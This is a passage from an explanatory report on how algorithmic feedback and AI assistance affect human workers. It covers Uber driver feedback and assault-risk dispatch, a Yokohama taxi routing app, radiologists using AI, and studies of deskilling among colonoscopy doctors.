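Most of the improvement came from the worst tenth of drivers. Access to the dashboard raised their score by 0.0015, closing only about 6% of the initial gap of about 0.027 between them and the rest. Athey and colleagues found no significant effect on any single measure, such as hard braking. In other cities, the effect on the score was stronger in San Francisco, somewhat weaker in Los Angeles, Washington and Boston, and absent in New York. Detailed feedback probably helps the worst drivers a little, but this experiment gives no reason to expect a large fall in crashes.

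Warnings seem to help too. Uber notified drivers when their average rating fell below 4.6 stars and could eventually remove those below 4.4. After a warning, drivers handled their phones less and were more likely to mount them, and these changes lasted after their ratings recovered. Uber did not send warnings at random, and ratings often recover on their own after an unlucky run, but that does not explain why drivers handled their phones less.

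The 2019 version of the study found that UberX drivers drove better than taxi drivers, while the published version, *Service Quality on Online Platforms*, describes the two as comparable. Savchuk (2025) reports in *How Uber Steers Its Drivers Toward Better Performance* that the later analysis covered about 6.9 million UberX rides and that taxi drivers used their phones less and took quicker routes. Both versions found that feedback helped the worst drivers most.

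The AAA Foundation's *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* found larger effects outside ride-hailing. Participants who got phone feedback reduced speeding by 11–13% and hard braking by 16–21% compared with a group that researchers only observed. At Uber, even the comparison group got weekly reports, which may explain part of the difference. Handheld phone use did not improve in the AAA trial, which matters for drivers who receive trip offers by phone. According to Uber's *Driving Insights dashboard*, the company now offers feedback on phone handling, speeding, braking, acceleration and turning.

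### Location advice, distraction and fatigue

The field trials of location advice in China and Singapore measured its effect on drivers' income and the time they spent searching for passengers. They do not show whether following the advice leads to more crashes, distraction or fatigue.

In the 2019 version of the Chicago study, UberX drivers handled their phones far more than taxi drivers did on similar trips, by almost one standard deviation. Athey and colleagues attribute this to UberX drivers' greater need to use the app. The measure covers only the middle half of trips with a passenger, so it does not capture drivers reading a map of busy areas between trips. A spoken suggestion might distract drivers less than a map, but those who follow it may drive farther.

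Fatigue is a more obvious worry with preferential assignment than with location advice. The Asian platform's priority rule rewards long hours and consecutive hours late at night. Drivers may keep working to protect a high score when they would otherwise go home.

### Matching by assault risk

Uber also uses matching to reduce sexual assault and other conflict between drivers and passengers. Nilles (2025), writing for the company in *Uber's record on safety is clear*, describes the system, Safety Risk Assessed Dispatch. If a new passenger requests a late-night ride in an area known for nightlife, for example, the software may favour an experienced driver with good feedback from late-night trips. The system changes which driver the passenger gets instead of issuing a warning, so there is no recommendation to follow or override.

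Nilles, who heads safety for Uber in the Americas, credits the system with a 10% reduction in the rate of sexual assault and misconduct reports since its launch. She calls this part of a 44% fall between 2017 and 2022, but the 44% refers only to reports of serious sexual assault. Her statement does not explain how Uber separated the system's effect from that of its other safety measures, so outsiders cannot use it to check the 10% figure.

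Court documents are less favourable to the system. heise online's *Uber* reports that the system, which Uber developed in 2018, could correctly predict 15% of sexual assaults. It also reports that, according to a 2024 internal document, the system was still arranging rides it had classed as high-risk.

The 15% figure is hard to judge without knowing how many trips the system flagged. Nilles puts the rate of the most serious reports at one in 5 million trips, or 20 in 100 million. If the system flagged the riskiest 1% of those 100 million trips and caught 15% of the cases, it would flag a million trips to catch 3 cases. Refusing all the flagged trips would strand hundreds of thousands of passengers for each assault prevented, and Nilles argues that some of them would then drive drunk or walk home. Sending another driver disrupts passengers much less, so a platform can do it for many trips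 even when the prediction is poor.

Deciding whether to keep a driver on the platform requires a different calculation, because a driver's risk adds up over many trips. The Star's *Flagged for sexual misconduct, many Uber drivers stay on the road* (2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a 2017 internal Uber study in which incidents were 12 times more likely when a driver had earlier reports of sexual misconduct. At the average rate, about one in 1,000 drivers would face one of the most serious reports over 5,000 trips. If the 12-fold difference also holds for those reports, about one in 80 drivers with an earlier report would face one. That is a strong reason to investigate the earlier report instead of relying on better matching.

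Nilles writes that Uber bans drivers after multiple safety reports, even less serious ones, but The New York Times' *Uber's Festering Sexual Assault Problem* (2025) found that many drivers with records of complaints stayed on the road until passengers accused them of serious assault. In one case, the driver had twice been accused of making inappropriate comments. The ride should have taken 22 minutes but lasted about five hours, and the passenger did not answer three automated attempts to contact them. Better matching might have prevented the ride, and a person alerted to the unanswered messages could have stepped in during it.

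### When a robotaxi asks for help

Software drives a robotaxi and can request help from a remote worker when it meets something it cannot handle, such as a blocked road. If the worker only suggests what to do, the person gives the recommendation and the software may follow or reject it, which reverses the usual roles. If the worker can control the car directly, a slow connection or a misread camera image is itself a danger. In either case, the number of requests is a poor measure of safety, because cautious settings can raise it and problems the software fails to detect produce no request.

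## Who gains from advice and what happens to skill

Uber's driving dashboard helped the worst tenth of drivers most. If advice on finding passengers or reading scans also helps the weakest performers most, it will narrow the gap between weak and strong performers. It could also erode people's skills, because those who rely on software get less practice working without it.

### Taxi drivers in Yokohama

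Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, studied an app called AI Navi in Yokohama, Japan. The taxi drivers in the study picked up passengers who hailed them on the street, since Japan did not then permit services such as Uber. They worked for taxi firms, usually kept 45% to 60% of their fares and did not pay for fuel. Excluding breaks, they spent 58% of their working time looking for passengers.

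In December 2019, the app's developer gave it free to about 500 drivers. When a driver switched it on, it showed the route with the best predicted chance of finding a passenger. Drivers got no reward for using it and no penalty for ignoring it. They had it on in only 5% of 62,309 searches for passengers, and 61% of the 520 drivers never used it.

Searches with the app on lasted an average of 15.6 minutes, compared with 11.7 minutes for those without it. This is partly because drivers turned to the app when business was slow, and partly because very short searches left little time to switch it on. Kanazawa and colleagues therefore estimated how the chance of finding a passenger at each moment changed once the app was on. They compared searches by the same driver and adjusted for area, date and hour.

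They also used the previous passenger's destination as an instrument, a factor that affects whether a driver uses the app but is otherwise unrelated to how the search goes. Passengers choose where they get out, and a driver who ends up in an unfamiliar area is more likely to want help. Searches may also take longer in unfamiliar areas, so the researchers adjusted for how long each driver usually searched there. A second instrument, how often the driver had already used the app, predicted use much more strongly than unfamiliarity did, but it is less convincing because drivers who find an app useful will use it more.

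After the basic adjustments, searches were 5.1% shorter with the app (95% confidence interval roughly 1% to 9%). The instrumental-variable estimate was 4.7%. The researchers measured each driver's skill from searches in October and November. The app shortened searches by 7.4% for the least skilled third of drivers, 6.1% for the middle third and 0.2% for the most skilled third. The least skilled third normally took about two-thirds longer to find a passenger than the most skilled, and the app narrowed that gap by about 14%.

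Kanazawa and colleagues published the study in *Management Science* in February 2026. The University of Tokyo's *AI narrows the productivity gap* (2025), which summarises the published version, also reports a 7% gain for low-skilled drivers and little gain for high-skilled ones. The 5% average comes from the 2022 working paper.

The difference between the groups is less certain than the average. If each third used the app about equally often, a rough calculation gives the 7-point gap a margin of error of about 10 points. Skilled drivers followed the suggested routes about as often as the others (64% compared with 62%), so they were not simply ignoring the advice. They may already have known where to go. They may also have opened the app only when they were badly stuck, which would hide some of its benefit. The adjustment for area would not fully correct for this, because Yokohama's 18 wards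 average 24 square kilometres and a driver can be on a quiet street in a busy ward.

A low-skilled driver who always used the app would save about 4% of working time. Yet low-skilled drivers switched it on in only 5.2% of searches, barely more than high-skilled drivers (4.8%). Kanazawa and colleagues suggest that drivers may not have noticed a saving of about a minute per search. This is plausible because search times vary by roughly ten minutes, so a driver would need hundreds of searches with and without the app to detect the difference. The average driver made only 120 searches in the whole month.

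### Which radiologists benefit

It is harder to predict which radiologists will benefit from AI. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 radiologists from Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment. They measured error as the gap between the probability a radiologist gave and the experts' probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The effect of seeing the AI's predictions ranged from a 1.4-point reduction in error to a 1.3-point increase.

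Radiologists' years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and past use of AI tools did not predict which of them improved. When Yu and colleagues combined all three factors in a model, the radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points and the rest by 0.09. Radiologists who made larger errors unaided did not reliably gain more either.

Weaker radiologists can appear to gain more from AI purely by chance if their unaided error and their improvement are measured on the same patients. Suppose two radiologists both have a long-run error of 10 points, and AI helps neither of them. On one set of X-rays, luck gives the first an error of 12 and the second an error of 8. If both then have an error of 10 with AI, the first seems to have improved by two points and the second to have worsened by two. Yu and colleagues avoided this by measuring unaided error and improvement on different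 patients. When they used the same patients for both, a strong but false link appeared. The Yokohama study avoids this problem because it measured skill in earlier months.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, re-examined the experiment with all 227 radiologists, counting each judgement as right or wrong. Average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Less accurate radiologists gained slightly more, but this link narrowly missed statistical significance on its own. The link was clearer when Martin also accounted for calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched their accuracy.

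Among equally accurate radiologists, the better calibrated gained more from AI. On Martin's estimates, a radiologist one standard deviation below average in accuracy and one above average in calibration would gain about 1.7 percentage points, while one with the opposite traits would lose about 0.7. People plausibly use advice better when they know how often they are wrong. But good average calibration does not mean that a radiologist knows *which* answers are wrong, since someone who is 90% sure of every answer and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated.

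The result for calibration is also fragile. It was not statistically significant when radiologists had the patient's clinical history, as they often would in a hospital, although the link with accuracy was. It was weaker, too, with a more detailed measure of calibration. However, Martin and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among online participants who judged whether people in photographs were over 21, which is some reason to take it seriously.

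### Trainees and specialists

Studies that compare trainees with specialists more often find that the less experienced gain most. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a 2026 review, reports this pattern for fractures and includes emergency physicians and other non-specialists among the less experienced readers. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, AI raised sensitivity by 4.7 percentage points among junior residents, 8.7 among senior residents and 2.0 among consultants.

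The consultants' gain was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval reached 6.4 points, so they may have gained as much as the junior residents. The senior residents gained more than the junior ones, which does not fit a simple rule that AI helps the least experienced most.

Other reviews give similar reasons for caution. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* found that AI assistance improved lung nodule detection by 17.4 points for junior readers and 11 points for senior ones. According to the review, these figures should not be compared, because only one study covered senior readers and the studies defined "junior" differently. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found several studies in which less experienced readers benefited more, but many had only one reader in a group. For three-dimensional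 mammograms, *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* found no significant improvement for either junior or senior radiologists.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also found no clear relationship between radiologists' experience and their agreement with the AI blood-clot software in daily work, although some radiologists rejected half of its positive findings and others accepted nearly all of them.

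### Why drivers and radiologists may differ

A driver who knows little about an area can just follow the app's route, but a radiologist has to combine the AI's probability with their own reading. Radiologists did this badly in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. Less skilled radiologists have more room to improve, but they may not improve if they misjudge the AI's evidence.

The range of skill among participants also matters. Yokohama's least skilled drivers were far slower than the best, while the radiologists in the X-ray experiment were all qualified. Fracture studies that compare emergency doctors with imaging specialists cover a wider range, which may be why they find a clearer difference.

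Drivers also chose when to use the app, whereas researchers chose which X-rays came with AI in the experiment. The Yokohama result therefore applies to searches where drivers wanted help. If radiologists could ask for AI only when they were unsure, the less skilled might benefit more, provided they knew when to ask.

### Detection without AI in Poland

Yasutora Watanabe, one of the Yokohama researchers, called the app a "deskilling" technology, meaning that it reduces skilled drivers' advantage. *Deskilling* more often means that people perform worse unaided after working with an algorithm. The best-known evidence of this in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspected growths on the live video.

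*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of each colonoscopy determined whether the software was on, so doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

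Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

One objection is that the doctors may have inspected the bowel less carefully because they were busier. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the inspections took. But much of the increase occurred because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study did not count the screening colonoscopies that stopped,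 so the doctors were not necessarily busier overall.

The change in patients is a bigger problem. People from the waiting list may have been less likely to have adenomas, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients. The recorded differences explain little of the fall in the detection rate. Patients' median age dropped from 62 to 59, which by a rough calculation would lower the rate by about one percentage point, while a larger share of men would raise it by about half a point. Unrecorded differences could have had a larger effect.

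The trial began assigning colonoscopies to AI or no AI by date only after the software had arrived, so the comparison with earlier months is not randomised. There were no centres without AI to show how rates would have changed anyway. Rates fell most at the two centres where they were initially highest, as expected if those initial rates were high partly by luck.

The study's results with AI add to the doubt. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% before it arrived. A change in the patients would explain both figures more simply than a loss of skill too large for the software to make up for. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy, the kind that matter most, was also almost unchanged.

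If the fall is real, it may come more from a change in attention than from lost ability. A doctor with 28 years' experience is unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like, but might start waiting for the software's marks instead of searching. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the study, suggests that doctors may shift their effort to other parts of the examination. It recommends regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In their reply, the Polish researchers describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

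### What happened when doctors lost the software

The most useful follow-up is a Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the Norwegian percentages below are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

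| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it, but had no significant effect on the experienced ones. After the software was gone, neither group differed significantly from its starting level.

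The less experienced group's detection rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3% mostly because of a change in which doctors did the colonoscopies, rather than learning. The three doctors with the lowest initial rates did 299 of the group's 678 colonoscopies in the first phase and only 56 of 476 in the last. After adjustment, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same in both phases. The last phase came about 17 months after the first on average, so ordinary improvement with practice could have hidden some deskilling.

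For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. This makes a loss as large as the Polish one less likely but does not rule out a smaller one. The measure also includes only growths of at least 5 mm, so it would not show whether doctors had begun to miss smaller ones.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Any deskilling may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. That would be good for their long-term ability, but it would not help patients examined without AI at a hospital that has it in only some rooms.

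Okumura and colleagues studied that arrangement at a Japanese centre, which installed the software in half of its rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports on 4,712 matched colonoscopies over three years. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved further, and those who had started with low rates did not change significantly. This is evidence against lasting deskilling, but three years of practice could have offset a loss of skill. The study was not randomised, and the research team included developers of the software, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

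A critical letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors in this study found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI. It suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. A difference that large seems more likely to come from differences between the patients, since invasive cancers are usually harder to miss than small adenomas. If so, the two groups were less well matched than they appeared, although this matters less for the trend within the rooms without AI.

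### Can people learn from the software?

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with detection software later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. The study covered only six doctors, so one or two unusually careful people could have produced the result.

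Evidence from the Kenyan clinics that used a language model to check clinicians' work is stronger. Clinicians who saw its warnings began to make fewer mistakes before any warning appeared. They had to record a decision before the software gave feedback, so they learned from each warning what they had got wrong. Polyp software marks a growth while the doctor is still looking, so the doctor may never learn whether they would have found it alone. That may explain why the less experienced Norwegian doctors did not keep their gains, but nobody has tested the two kinds of feedback against each other.

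Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the staggered introduction of the blood-clot software to estimate its effect on radiologists' diagnostic skill. They will have to separate that effect from the effect of practice, because the average radiologist went from reading 5.3 blood-clot scans a month to 10.4 during the study.

### Drivers' unaided skill

There is much less evidence on drivers. Kanazawa and colleagues compared the first two weeks of the Yokohama trial with the rest of the month and found that the app's benefit did not grow. This suggests that drivers did not get better at using the app, but it doesn't show whether they got better or worse at finding passengers without it. The app was on in one search out of twenty, so a month was probably too short for that skill to change in either direction.

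The DiDi and Singapore trials of location advice did not test drivers' unaided skill either. An app that shows new drivers the busy streets could shorten the weeks they often need to learn their local market, or it could leave them with no knowledge of their own. A platform could test which happens by giving new drivers advice for several months and then withdrawing it from some of them, as Wang and Baiocchi propose for such tools in general.

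Losing skill would matter little to drivers while the app reliably sends them where they would earn most. It would matter more if the platform began sending them where it needed cars instead, because drivers who no longer knew the city would find it harder to notice the change.
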